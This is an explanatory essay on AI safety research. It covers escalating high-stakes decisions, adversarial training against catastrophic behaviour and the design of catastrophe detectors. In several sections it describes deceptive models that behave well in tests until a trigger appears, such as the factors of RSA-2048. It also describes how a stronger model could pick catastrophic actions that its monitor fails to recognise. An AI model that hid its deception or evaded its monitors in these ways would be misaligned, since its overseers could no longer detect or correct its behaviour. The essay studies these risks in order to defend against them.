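Zhu's definition has two limits as a standard for escalation. It measures S against A's own judgment, and Zhu noted that people's ideas of what is high-impact are often wrong, so even a perfectly calibrated system would share A's mistakes. It also restricts only the miss rate, so a system that called every action high-impact, and therefore escalated everything, would satisfy it with ε = 0.

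Claims 4 and 5 rest on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot easily put into words. Zhu described an awkward friend who takes slips of paper with clever replies on a date and reads from them when he is stuck. It is easy to explain that the slips may make his date feel bad, but much harder to explain what is wrong with them in a way that prevents similar mistakes. He may give up the slips and do something equally jarring the next week. A stakes classifier trained on a list of grave actions could fail in the same way, by learning the listed actions without learning what makes them grave.

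Christiano answered that such examples may show that people have a lot of implicit knowledge, but not that an AI needs human concepts to be safe. A classifier can catch the grave cases without drawing the line exactly where a person would. It can be far more cautious than a person, as long as the teacher has time to answer the extra questions.

### Failing to notice what one does not understand

Wei Dai's original post has a closer parallel to the student's problem. Christiano's scheme breaks tasks into pieces small enough that no single piece is likely to mislead or manipulate the person who handles it. Wei Dai objected that people who see only small pieces lose much of what they know, including their sense of when something is unclear. For example, someone who knows a language only slightly misreads an ambiguous sentence without realizing it has a second reading, so they have no reason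 to ask.

The two of them tried this on a sentence about undisciplined children, some of whom could not sit still. It can mean that only some of the undisciplined children were restless, or that undisciplined children in that class tended to be restless. Christiano's sketch of how his scheme would analyse the sentence easily reached the first meaning. He thought the system could find the second only by searching a very large database or deliberately looking for nearby meanings that someone might have intended. A weaker version of the system would do neither, so it would answer without detecting any ambiguity to ask about.

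Christiano hoped that the ability to detect ambiguity would grow as the system was amplified, but he conceded that he was not optimistic about finding a simple starting point that already had it. Ambiguity may be harder to detect than stakes, though, because the wording of a sentence doesn't show that it has a second meaning, while a contract usually includes its duration.

### Uneven competence

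Christiano thought Zhu was imagining an AI that is "really smart in some ways and implausibly dumb in others". He said that in many of Zhu's examples, the AI would be worse than existing machine learning at predicting which cases a person would consider potentially catastrophic.

Another participant in the thread, probably Wei Dai, asked why such an AI was implausible. Nobody knew whether every skill would still work when split among many workers who each see only a small part of a question. Even if every skill did, some might need many more rounds of amplification than others, so at any given stage the system could be far ahead of people in one area and behind them in another. The student also has to learn each skill from examples during distillation, and a failure in either process is enough to leave it weak in an area. The participant also asked which existing machine-learning system Christiano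 had in mind and whether anyone had built it, but the exchange ends without an answer.

Suppose a hospital's student is excellent at contracts and software but poor at pharmacy. It escalates a perpetual licence and a command to delete a database. When it reorders ward supplies, it replaces a slow-release tablet with a cheaper version that releases the whole dose at once. The order is small and the hospital can cancel it, so a test for irreversibility and resource use doesn't flag it. The student hasn't learned that the two tablets differ, so it makes the mistake and fails to recognize the danger. This is the worst arrangement for an operator, because the student misses the inputs on which it is most likely to err.

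*The limits of corrigibility* (2018) argues that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out what people value, and that this matters more as an AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-term. If that is right, recognizing that a decision matters gets harder as the stakes rise.

Wei Dai has returned to the subject in an interview for the podcast of Forethought, a research organization. The interview covers whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science, as well as "illegible problems", which are crucially important but which almost nobody has noticed. Developers could not easily train a stakes classifier to flag these problems, since the people labeling the training examples would not flag them either.

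Christiano's broader reply in 2018 was about which problems to work on first. Using terms from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, he wanted to start with designs that stay safe as a system becomes more capable, then move to ones that stay safe when some parts of a system are much more capable than others, and finally to ones that stay safe when a system is less capable than expected. He thought the last problem would be the easiest, and that researchers would learn the most about it from ordinary progress in AI.

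That progress has weakened claim 6. Zhu and Wei Dai worried about systems that start without most of what people know about one another. A student today is usually a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, so it starts with many human concepts of harm. This supports Christiano's view for familiar dangers. It is a weaker answer to the objection about uneven competence, because a small model can learn common sense about contracts and still know little about tablets.

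### Applying the irreversibility test

In the same thread, Christiano listed seven mistakes an AI might make and asked Rob Bensinger of MIRI whether they would count as alignment failures. Zhu replied that he feared these kinds of mistakes and that the AI should consult people before making any of them. Christiano said simple arguments would show that every item was important, except possibly the one about acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but act on predictions of each other. A strict test that looks only at proposed actions is worse at recognizing that these items matter.

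| The AI's mistake | What the test would find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It makes a binding agreement with a competitor that people would later consider poor | A permanent commitment | Caught |
| It accepts too high a risk of extinction when deciding how hard to fight for its user's values | A possible loss that nobody could reverse | Caught |
| It gives in to someone who credibly threatens to blow up the world | A transfer of resources under an explicit threat | Caught |
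| Under competitive pressure, it runs simulations that turn out to contain terrible suffering | A large use of computing power, or an ordinary job if the simulations are small | Partly caught |
| It avoids agreements with competitors out of caution, and they overtake it | A refusal that seems to keep its options open | Missed |
| It develops too slowly and loses half the value of the universe | No single action to examine | Missed |
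| It overlooks a chance for acausal trade that disappears once it becomes too powerful | No action at all | Missed |

The test catches mistaken actions but misses mistaken failures to act. Christiano could reply that it should also cover plans, since how fast to expand is obviously a high-stakes question once somebody asks it. He also considered the missed trade more of a gradual problem than a catastrophe. But a student that handles one input at a time may never be asked how fast to expand. Its inaction then resembles the harm that builds up from small decisions, which no test of single inputs can find.

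The simulations are the hardest case for Christiano. In his version, the AI is properly uncertain about consciousness and knows that it is taking a moral risk, so it has a reason to ask. An AI that had never considered whether a simulation could suffer would treat it as an ordinary computing job. For such cases, Bensinger mentioned a policy of leaving "a wide berth around anything remotely mindcrime-like", where mindcrime means harm to conscious beings inside a computation. The AI could follow this policy without a theory of consciousness, but it would need a rough idea of which programs might qualify.

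Zhu's own examples also differ in how easily the stakes can be recognized. When an AI helps a programmer build a web app, the worst outcome is that the programmer has to restore an earlier version of the code, which Zhu agreed isn't catastrophic. Choosing a new chief executive is so plainly important that any test would flag it. But in his example of a self-driving car, an image classifier might mistake a stop sign for an advertisement. The rest of the system would then have no reason to treat driving past it as irreversible, because the test depends on a correct description of the situation.

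The student also has to judge how much an irreversible action would change, which takes some knowledge of what people care about. Nobody can unsend an email, but a student that escalated every email would be useless. The reply "Agreed, go ahead" uses almost no resources and looks like thousands of others, but it may commit a company to a ten-year contract.

### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute is about how often high stakes are not obvious from the input. Christiano thought subtle, well-meant mistakes with catastrophic results were quite rare, and a much smaller problem than AI systems that do not try to do what people want. Most of the accidental catastrophes he did expect were events like starting a nuclear war by mistake, and he did not think making an AI generalize like a human was an especially good remedy for those. Zhu expected a catastrophe by default if an AI did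 very general work without generalizing as people do.

Zhu thought playing Go, proving theorems and a large share of engineering automation could be safe without human-like generalization. He believed Christiano agreed, and that they differed over whether very general tasks require such generalization or can be broken down into safe narrow ones. On this view, a student that only processes invoices is a more promising candidate than a general assistant, provided its training covers the ways an invoice can be dangerous.

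The two views also differed on whether a student that is weak in a field is worse at recognizing high-stakes decisions there. If irreversibility and resource use look much the same in every field, a student that is bad at pharmacy can still recognize a dangerous order. But if recognition requires knowledge of the field, the student will miss high-stakes decisions most often in the fields where its answers are worst.

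The remaining issue is how many false alarms an operator can tolerate. An operator can make Christiano's simple test safer by having it flag more inputs. Zhu compared the result to a founder who hires a chief executive with a business degree but little feel for the company, and keeps a veto over every proposal. The founder would still do most of the thinking, and the executive would become a tool for routine business tasks.

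Under the expected-loss rule, the number of false alarms an operator can accept depends heavily on the teacher's price. Suppose again that one question in 10,000 is grave, with $1 million at stake, and that escalating it prevents an average loss of $90. Escalating a routine question costs ten cents and prevents four cents of loss, so each false alarm has a net cost of six cents. The operator breaks even at about 1,500 false alarms for each grave question, a false-alarm rate of 15%, which a crude test might achieve.

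If the teacher is a person who costs $5 per question, the operator can afford only about 17 false alarms for each grave question, a false-alarm rate of less than 0.2%. The student must then distinguish the dangerous email from thousands of similar ones, which takes more of the understanding that Zhu thought it would lack. With $100 million at stake and the same error rates, the affordable false-alarm rate rises again, to about 18%. Christiano's approach is therefore most practical when the teacher is cheap or the possible loss is very large.

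### What would count as evidence

An experiment could test which view is right by comparing a student's skill in each field with its ability to recognize high stakes there. Suppose the student correctly answers 95% of software questions but only 60% of pharmacy questions. Specialists in each field pick out the questions on which a wrong answer would be ruinous, and the experimenters keep the false-alarm rate the same in both fields. If the student fails to flag 1% of the ruinous questions in both fields, Christiano is right that recognition is the easier skill. If it misses 1% in software and 20% in pharmacy, the objection about uneven competence is correct.

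The choice of questions could determine the result. If the experimenters ask people to invent high-stakes questions, they will mostly get obvious ones, full of words like "permanent" and "overdose", and a classifier could do well by spotting those words. A fair test would include high-stakes questions that only specialists would recognize as such, and harmless questions that sound alarming. Researchers have since tested activation probes and other low-compute classifiers on high-stakes inputs, so this part of the dispute is open to measurement.

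Testing claims 3 and 4 requires a different comparison. Developers could train a classifier on examples from several fields and test it on a field left out of training. If its miss rate stays low, the classifier has learned something general about stakes, possibly without using human concepts. If the miss rate rises sharply, Zhu's worry about generalization is justified.

Neither experiment would show how common hidden stakes are in real work. Christiano asked Zhu what kind of subtle, well-meant mistake he expected to be catastrophic. Records of serious accidents could help answer that, if investigators checked whether the decision that caused each one would have looked irreversible or expensive at the time to someone without specialist knowledge. If Christiano is right, it usually would have. If many accidents began with a cheap and apparently reversible choice, such as choosing the wrong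 tablet, that would support Zhu's view.

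## Training out catastrophic behaviour in advance

Zhu and Christiano both discussed systems that have time to consult someone after detecting a high-stakes decision. A self-driving car about to hit a pedestrian cannot wait for an engineer to review its next move. For such cases, Christiano proposed removing catastrophic behaviour from the student before deployment, using a judge who is available only during training.

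Ordinary training does not rule out catastrophic behaviour in advance. In *Handling adversarial errors*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano argued that some features of the world never appear in the training data, so developers can never say a model is fully trained and will make no more mistakes. Learning theory can limit the total number of errors but not when they happen, and they may happen when the stakes are highest. Even that limit assumes the system gets feedback. If people review a random 1% of decisions, a system makes an average of 99 bad decisions before someone corrects one. Christiano proposed building systems that can survive a few errors, but this does not help if the first error is catastrophic.

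### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano described his model in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016, reposted in 2019). An agent, A, acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript, τ, of everything the agent observed and did. For a student that answers single questions, a transcript is one question and one answer.

During training, an oracle can tell whether any transcript is catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle can be a person, such as a quality-assurance analyst. A powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person, so Christiano wanted its oracle to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent. In a student–teacher pair, the teacher could be the oracle.

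Developers can show the oracle invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can start before the agent has done anything in the world. Once a real episode begins, the agent cannot consult the oracle. If a real episode ever produces a catastrophic transcript, the method has failed, however much reward the agent had earned. Two quantities therefore measure performance:

- the probability of a catastrophic failure;
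- the total reward if no catastrophic failure occurs, compared with that of the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

In a second version of the model, the agent first trains on a large batch of episodes. Catastrophes in that batch carry no penalty, and only the agent's later behaviour counts.

Taylor and colleagues (2016) sought guarantees of the same kind, such as that "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes".

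### The hardening algorithm

If developers can query the oracle as often as they like, the problem has a simple solution. Before each real episode, they do the following:

1. Run A in every possible environment and show each transcript to the oracle.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to A's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.

The real episode starts only after a complete search has found no catastrophes. Christiano noted that for a competent learner, the number of catastrophes found is at most the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes.

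A bound of this form follows from a limit on regret, the amount by which A's total reward falls short of the best safe policy's. Let R be that limit, K the number of catastrophic transcripts found and E the number of real episodes. On each catastrophic transcript, A receives −1 and the safe policy would have earned at least 0, so A falls behind by at least 1. On each real episode, A can get ahead of the safe policy by at most 1. A's regret is therefore at least K − E. Since it cannot exceed R, K is at most R + E. For a competent learner, R grows more slowly than the number of transcripts, so the search must eventually stop finding catastrophes.

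The search in step 1 is the difficult part. If the environment can produce any of 10 observations at each of 20 time steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences. At a million sequences per second, searching them all once would take about three million years, and adding one more time step would make it thirty million.

### The game between agent and adversary

Christiano's practical substitute for the search is adversarial training. A second model, B, learns to play the part of the environment and tries to make A fail. Before each real episode, they play a game:

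1. Set a counter to zero.
2. A and B take turns, with A choosing actions and B choosing what A observes, until they have produced a transcript.
3. If the transcript is catastrophic, B wins. Add the transcript to A's training data with a reward of −1 and to B's with a reward of +1, and reset the counter.
4. If it is not catastrophic, add it to B's data with a reward of −1 and raise the counter by one.
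5. Once A has survived N games in a row, start the real episode.

Suppose A is the payment system and B plays the suppliers. B sends a familiar invoice with one digit of the bank account number changed, and A pays it. The oracle, which can check who owns the account, marks the transcript as catastrophic. A learns to avoid this mistake, while B learns that altered account numbers work and tries variations, such as an email announcing that the supplier has changed banks. A's training can therefore include dangerous inputs that closely resemble harmless ones, which Plaut and colleagues' distance check can miss.

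A run of wins for A is evidence only of how rarely B can beat it. If B could win one game in 1,000, it would have a 5% chance of losing 3,000 in a row, so 3,000 straight wins for A suggest that B wins less often than that. They do not show that A can resist a thief who uses a trick B never discovered. Christiano hoped B could become good enough that if it could not cause a catastrophe, the real environment could not either. But he saw serious problems with the method and did not think it could work on its own.

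### Whether a safe policy exists

The model assumes that some policy never leads to a catastrophe, no matter what the environment does. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, called this a strong assumption in the comments on Christiano's post. If the oracle judges only outcomes and the environment can do anything, some environment produces the bad outcome whatever the agent does. For example, a bank error could empty a company's account even if the payment system made no mistake. Either the model must limit what the environment can do, or the oracle must judge the agent's actions too.

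Another commenter, rmoehn, pointed out that Christiano's oracle does see the actions. It is meant to mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible ones that people could expect it to handle. Shah replied that the aim is then to avoid only the catastrophes that the agent could have foreseen. This requires the oracle to decide when the agent is responsible, which Shah thought Christiano should have stated. rmoehn agreed, and noted that an agent required to prevent every catastrophe would spend its resources on that instead of its task.

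What a weak student learns from training depends largely on whether the oracle judges it by its own knowledge or by the teacher's. If the oracle uses the student's knowledge, the hospital's student makes an honest mistake when it swaps the slow-release tablet for a cheaper one, and training will not correct it. If the oracle uses the teacher's knowledge, the student has to learn some pharmacy, or at least learn to leave such swaps to the teacher.

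The commenter avturchin proposed a substitute for the oracle, which is unavailable during real episodes. Developers would train a separate model to predict the oracle's verdicts, and the agent would use this model to detect catastrophes when it had no time to ask. The agent would also reject a plan, such as steering a car between two pedestrians in a controlled skid, if the model classified a slightly different version of it as catastrophic.

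### Malign and benign failures

In 2018 Christiano returned to the problem and divided failures into two kinds. In a benign failure, a system performs badly because it does not know how to handle a new situation. In a malign failure, it still acts competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thought benign failures were important, but that eliminating them in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. He hoped instead for a worst-case guarantee against malign failures, which he thought were less likely and perhaps avoidable.

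He admitted that the distinction between them is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts what people want and then searches for the plan that best fits the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search may find a plan that exploits the error, so an ordinary mistake leads the system to act competently against people's interests.

Most of the failures that concern an operator who escalates by stakes are benign, in the sense that the model has no hidden goal. For example, a student model might confidently give a child ten times the right dose by mistake. Christiano's programme could succeed completely at its narrower aim and still leave these errors in place.

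### Failures that take too long to find

Christiano's main worry about adversarial training was that the adversary will always miss something. He imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The 25th failure then takes about a year to find and the 35th more than a thousand years, so a thousand times as much computing power finds only about ten more failures. If real use amounts to a million times as much searching as training does, it will turn up about 20 failures that training missed.

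The doubling is only an assumption. Stephen McAleer was more hopeful about extra computing power in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk that Noam Brown presented on his behalf. McAleer argued that alignment needs methods that scale with the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and named adversarial training as a promising candidate.

Christiano suggested several ways to make the adversary's job easier. Developers could amplify the adversary, as they amplify the teacher, or redesign the student's inputs to be easier to fake. They could also give the adversary tools from research on verification and transparency.

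Verification means proving that no input makes a system behave badly. Such proofs are extremely hard for large networks, and they require an exact specification of bad behaviour. One of Christiano's ideas was to use a model of the overseer as the specification. This model could be slow, because developers would need it only while checking the student. Verification could then distill a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one. But the slow model would have to be trustworthy, and Christiano did not consider any of his ideas for specifications satisfactory on its own.

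Transparency means looking inside a model to see how it reaches its decisions. Christiano thought this was more promising for malign failures than for benign ones. Training makes a part of a network intelligent only if that part does something useful on the training data. A competent malign failure must therefore rely on parts that are already active during training, where developers can examine them. The student that confuses two tablets may have no such parts, because it lacks the knowledge to tell the tablets apart.

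Developers who find a failure this way can create similar examples and train on them. Christiano warned that many rounds of this could remove only the failures people understand. He thought developers who were at all unsure of their methods should treat even one potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Relaxed adversarial training

Some dangerous inputs are impossible to produce in training. In one of Christiano's examples, which Evan Hubinger discusses in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), a deceptive model could behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Nobody had published the factors when Hubinger wrote. An adversary that could not factor the number could never trigger the bad behaviour, but the factors might appear in the model's input years later, when someone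 publishes them.

Christiano's solution was to let the adversary describe such an input without producing it. He called the description a pseudo-input and set two conditions. It must still be easy enough for the agent to avoid unacceptable behaviour on every pseudo-input, and if the agent would behave unacceptably on any of them, the adversary must be able to find one easily. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a suitable description, but "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone" fails the first condition, because it assumes the agent's failure and no agent could be expected to pass.

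Hubinger replaced this restriction with probabilities. If α is a description, then

P(failure) ≥ P(α) · P(failure | α)

where P(α) is the chance that an input in real use fits the description, and P(failure | α) is the chance that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. The two sides are equal if α covers every input on which the model fails. The adversary looks for the description with the largest product, and training penalizes the model by that amount. Descriptions that assume failure no longer need a special rule, because an overseer that trusts the model will consider them very improbable.

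Suppose one input in a billion will contain the factors, and the overseer thinks the model would misbehave on such an input with probability 0.9. The probability of failure is then at least 0.9 in a billion per input, or about nine expected failures in ten billion inputs. The overseer can make this estimate without knowing the factors.

The overseer is an amplified version of the model itself, so developers have to prevent it from sharing the model's faults. It must also estimate both probabilities well, although it cannot test the model on the inputs in question. Hubinger considered it most critical that developers can find a capable model that is transparent enough for the overseer to be confident it is safe. Otherwise the overseer remains uncertain about every model, and training never ends.

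*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) applies the method directly to a student and teacher. The student trains both to imitate the amplified teacher and to lower the probability of catastrophe that the teacher assigns to it. In a simpler proposal, the teacher only inspects the student from time to time. Hubinger thought inspections would have to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appeared, because a deceptive student might learn to hide it.

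Another relaxation lets the adversary change the model's internal state. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that the ordinary method makes small changes to the input, while the latent version changes the internal state after the network's early layers have processed the input. This can set off a failure even if nobody knows which input would cause it. For example, an adversary might push the payment system toward the internal state that represents a trusted supplier, without forging an invoice. Christiano had warned that the adversary's power needs limits, since an adversary with too much control over a model's internals can make any model fail.

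According to *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier methods of this type find one internal change at a time, often aimed at a single harmful response, so the model trains against a narrow range of failures. The paper's adversary learns several changes together by maximizing the nuclear norm of a matrix that records how each one shifts the model's behaviour. This norm is large when the shifts are both strong and varied. The method trains models to refuse harmful requests, which is a different task from recognizing a high-stakes input that looks routine.

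### Knowing that the search is complete

A commenter on Christiano's 2018 essay accepted that an adversary with enough extra information might find every dangerous failure, but doubted that developers could know it had found them all. A single missed failure could cause a catastrophe. The commenter also expected verification to need vastly more queries than training, and thought transparency would improve safety but not guarantee it.

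Christiano replied that verifying the safe behaviour might take few extra resources if that behaviour is easy to achieve and the task itself takes up almost all of the model's capacity. The commenter agreed that verification would not necessarily be an obstacle. Christiano's reply answers the objection about resources, but it doesn't explain how developers would know they had found every failure.

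In a separate exchange, Christiano said his reply rested on the hope that a model can keep "an extremely wide safety margin" and avoid anything that might be irreversibly destructive. Once a model seems safe, developers can also freeze it and continue the search for much longer. A critic answered that this fails when an AI does something important, such as helping to prevent a nuclear war, because avoiding catastrophe is then part of all its reasoning.

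Experience with chatbots supports the doubts about completeness. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described how GPT-4 would refuse a plainly harmful question but answer it if someone rephrased it in any of a huge number of ways. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* instead proposes estimating the probability of failures that no search has found.

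### A student that never acts alone on a grave input

None of these proposals was designed for escalation by stakes, but the same training could teach the student to pass every high-stakes input to the teacher rather than handle every one well itself. The following argument that this is easier is an inference from Christiano's model.

Training can give the student an extra action, "escalate", that slightly reduces its reward, and the oracle can mark a transcript as a failure whenever the student acts alone on a grave input. Shah's objection is then much weaker, because a safe policy certainly exists, which is to escalate every input. The small penalty discourages the student from doing that. The oracle's job is also easier, because it only has to judge the question, not the answer.

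The adversary would also find failures much faster if acting alone counted as a failure. In the earlier example, the student mishandled one large transfer in 10,000, so an adversary that sends ordinary transfers and waits for a mistake needs about 10,000 attempts on average. Under the new rule, it only needs to find one transfer that the student handles alone, even correctly. That makes the rule stricter, but it also gives the student far more examples to learn from.

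Ziegler, Nix and colleagues found in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that very conservative thresholds barely reduced the quality of a story-writing model's output, which is some evidence that caution need not make a model much less useful.

The argument is weaker in four situations.

**There is no time to escalate.** Christiano removed the oracle for this reason. A payment system can hold an invoice overnight, but a car has to act immediately. Braking may be a safe default on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway. Where no safe default exists, the student itself has to act well.

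**The oracle does not recognize the stakes.** If neither the adversary nor the oracle recognizes that the two tablets differ, the student's training data will never include the swap labelled as a failure. Adding a pharmacist to the teacher's team would solve this for tablets, but not for dangers nobody on the team knows about.

**Testing cannot cover enough cases.** Hubinger considered a model whose chance of failure is the same on every input, in testing and in use, and assumed that, before testing, every value of that chance is equally likely. After m tests without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next n uses is n/(m + n + 1). If the student will meet 10,000 high-stakes inputs, developers need about 990,000 successful tests on such inputs to reduce the probability of any failure to 1%. The tests have to be typical of real use, so the adversary's unusual inputs do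 not count.

A deceptive student could escalate every high-stakes input in training and then act without escalating once it sees the factors of RSA-2048. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this, so developers would still need transparency tools or relaxed adversarial training.

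## What a catastrophe detector has to achieve

Adversarial training needs a judge that can mark catastrophic outputs. Christiano assumed that developers had one and called it an oracle. In 2024, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, which works on Christiano's theoretical programme, described what a software version would have to achieve and how they might try to build it.

### Two required properties

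Their example is a powerful engineering assistant, M. It reads a project description, x, and suggests an action, M(x). It must never suggest one that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The catastrophe detector, C, reads the action and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The researchers want to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from a distribution of inputs, D

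This is how often the detector would flag M's suggestions on inputs of a certain kind. For some tasks, C also has to read x, because whether 500 milligrams is an overdose depends on the patient's weight.

The researchers define "catastrophic" narrowly. They include the destruction of all life on Earth, but class a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as merely undesirable. A hospital or a bank would use a much broader definition, which makes detection harder because smaller disasters take more forms and look more like ordinary work.

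The detector needs two properties:

1. It has a reasonable chance of catching every output of M that people would consider a catastrophe.
2. Developers can find a useful M that almost never triggers it.

Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a detector that flags everything has the first and one that flags nothing has the second. The second property allows some false alarms, as long as some useful model can avoid them. For example, if C wrongly flags every plan that uses explosives, M can learn to propose other ways of digging a tunnel and still be useful.

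The researchers say they do not know how to build a detector with both properties. They gave the problem low priority because they thought they were more likely to fail at estimating the probability of a catastrophe than at defining catastrophe in a way that made the estimate worthwhile.

### A weaker model as the judge

Their default design uses a weaker AI system that developers trust to check the stronger one's suggestions. Suppose M designs a chemical plant in a minute. The weaker model could spend a week examining each part of the design. It could ask M what a valve is for and look for contradictions in the answers. It could also run experiments to test M's claims and look for side effects, such as a toxic by-product, and flag any part it did not understand. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman suggested building the detector from a group of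 GPT-5 models that investigate each output together.

One way this design can fail is that M may be so much more capable than the weaker model that it can suggest a catastrophic action the weaker model does not recognize as catastrophic. If the weaker model has even a small chance of recognizing each such action, the researchers think they can still tell a dangerous model from a safe one. But if it has no chance of recognizing some of them, and M can identify which ones, M can appear harmless and still cause a catastrophe.

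The weaker model may also flag harmless actions that even a benign M sometimes produces. The researchers compare this to image classifiers, which people can fool into giving almost any answer by slightly altering a picture. Some harmless plans might confuse the weaker model in the same way. Letting the weaker model flag whatever it does not understand makes these false alarms more common.

A student and teacher reverse the arrangement, because the judge can be the more capable of the two. The teacher can check the student's answers, and the student is unlikely to fool it. But having the teacher check every answer takes about as much compute as having it answer every question. A detector that uses little enough compute to check everything will probably be no more capable than the student and may share its errors, such as the swapped tablets. Letting the detector flag what it doesn't understand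 wouldn't help with that error, because nothing about the order looks unfamiliar.

### Training and live use need different detectors

In the comments on the essay, Mark Xu, who posted it, wrote that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be fine. He meant for a detector used in training. In live use, where the detector decides which outputs to block or escalate, one with that catch rate would let almost every catastrophe through. If a student proposed ten catastrophic actions over its lifetime, the chance of stopping at least one would be one in 100,000. A 99% chance of stopping all ten would require a miss rate of about 0.1%.

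Such a poor detector can still be useful in training because of how the researchers expect models to behave. Even a deceptive model that is very good at recognizing tests will occasionally mistake one for real use and act on its plan. A benign model will almost never take a catastrophic action, because such actions are usually too complicated to take by accident. The detector therefore only has to assign a higher probability of catastrophe to the deceptive model's behavior than to the benign model's, and both probabilities can be tiny.

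Suppose the deceptive model produces a catastrophic output in one test in a million, and the detector catches one in a million of those outputs. The detector then flags the deceptive model with probability one in a trillion per test. If it never flags a benign model, the two models have different probabilities of being flagged, and developers who could measure such small probabilities could train the deceptive model to make flags less likely.

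False alarms can hide this difference. The table gives the probability that each of three hypothetical detectors flags an output in testing, and how each would perform in live use. The false-alarm rates are those left after a benign model has learned to avoid all the alarms it can.

| Chance of catching a catastrophe | False-alarm rate | Benign model's probability | Deceptive model's probability | Catastrophes missed in live use |
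|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 10^-12 | 999,999 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 10^-9 | 1.001 × 10^-9 | 999,999 in 1,000,000 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 1% | 1.0001% | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a false-alarm rate of one in a billion makes the deceptive model look almost the same as the benign one. The third detector has the same problem in training, but it would work well in live use with a cheap teacher, where an operator can tolerate many false alarms. A detector for live use therefore needs a low miss rate, while one for training can have a very high miss rate but must produce almost no unavoidable false alarms.

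A poor detector also does not give the real probability of a catastrophe. An estimate of 10^-12 could mean that the model acts catastrophically on one input in a million and the detector catches one in a million of those cases. It could also mean that the model acts catastrophically on one input in a trillion and the detector catches every case. In *Low Probability Estimation*, David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center, distinguishes two uses of such an estimate. Developers can train a model to lower the estimate without treating it as a real probability, but they need a real probability to argue that a system is safe enough to deploy.

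### Whether training demands the same robustness

Xu's one-in-a-million figure comes from a discussion, in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's essay, of whether training against a detector is any easier than using it live. A commenter pointed out that training against a live monitor fails if the model learns to fool the monitor, and expected training against an estimated probability to fail for the same reason, so the detector would have to be robust in both cases, as would the estimation method. Xu agreed that the detector had to be "reasonably robust" and then gave the figure.

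The condition allows a very low average catch rate, but the detector must meet the minimum for "any particular catastrophe". Suppose one detector catches 99.9% of catastrophes but never catches a delayed chemical reaction, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of catching each catastrophe. If the student's mistakes are unintentional, the first detector is far better in live use. But training against it doesn't penalize delayed reactions, so a malicious model can switch to them, whereas training against the second detector penalizes every kind of catastrophe.

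The detector also needs some chance of catching each individual catastrophic action. If it always gives the same result for the same action and recognizes only one catastrophic action in a million, training can remove that action and leave the other 999,999. Making some of the detector's choices random, such as which parts of a plan it examines closely, would help give every catastrophic action some chance of detection.

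A detector used in training can therefore be less accurate than one in live use, but it must have no blind spots that the model can find. This may be harder to verify than accuracy. An operator can estimate the average miss rate by testing the detector on a large sample of known catastrophic outputs, but such a test cannot prove that every possible catastrophe has at least a one-in-a-million chance of detection.

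### When there is no safe default

The researchers assumed that C would be too slow to run on every output after deployment, since a careful investigation may take far longer than M takes to answer. They added that blocking an action can itself be catastrophic if the system has no safe action to take instead.

The same commenter had suggested that if the detector were a single quick check by a weaker model, operators could solve most of the problem by running it live. Xu replied that live monitoring lets developers retrain a model after they find a catastrophe, but does not give them a model that is unlikely to cause one in the first place. There might also be no safe fallback while the monitor runs. The commenter accepted this and agreed that removing catastrophic behaviour beforehand is valuable when there is no time or money to retrain during use.

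Suppose a student controls a power grid and has seconds to respond when a line fails. The wrong response blacks out the region, and so does no response. The student makes one mistake in 10,000 such emergencies. A live detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would block about 100 correct responses, causing about 100 more blackouts. It would prevent none, because blocking the one wrong response also causes a blackout.

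More generally, let q be the probability that a flagged action is catastrophic, L the loss if it is, and F the expected loss from the fallback, including any delay while the teacher decides. Blocking is worthwhile when q·L > F. If holding a $1 million payment overnight costs $10, blocking flagged payments is worthwhile when more than one in 100,000 would lose the full amount. On the grid, F equals L, so blocking is never worthwhile, however accurate the detector is.

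The operator can lower F before an emergency. For example, engineers and the teacher could prepare a tested procedure that isolates the damaged part of the grid, and the student could switch to it whenever the detector flags the student's own plan. This only works for foreseen emergencies. A detector that developers use only in training avoids the problem, because nothing depends on the system's response while the detector is running.

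### Looking benign for the wrong reason

The Center proposes fixing blind spots by examining why an action looks benign. The action may look benign because it is, or because M carefully chose it to look that way. A method called mechanistic anomaly detection would distinguish the two by examining the model's internal calculations.

Neyman set out the plan in 2025:

1. Build C well enough that M can fool it only by deliberately working out how.
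2. Build an explanation, in terms of the internal calculations of M and C, of why C normally returns 0 on the training inputs.
3. Use the explanation to build an anomaly detector, A, which returns 1 if C returns 0 for an unusual reason.
4. Train M to minimize the average of max{C(M(x)), A(x)}, while an adversary looks for inputs that make it large.

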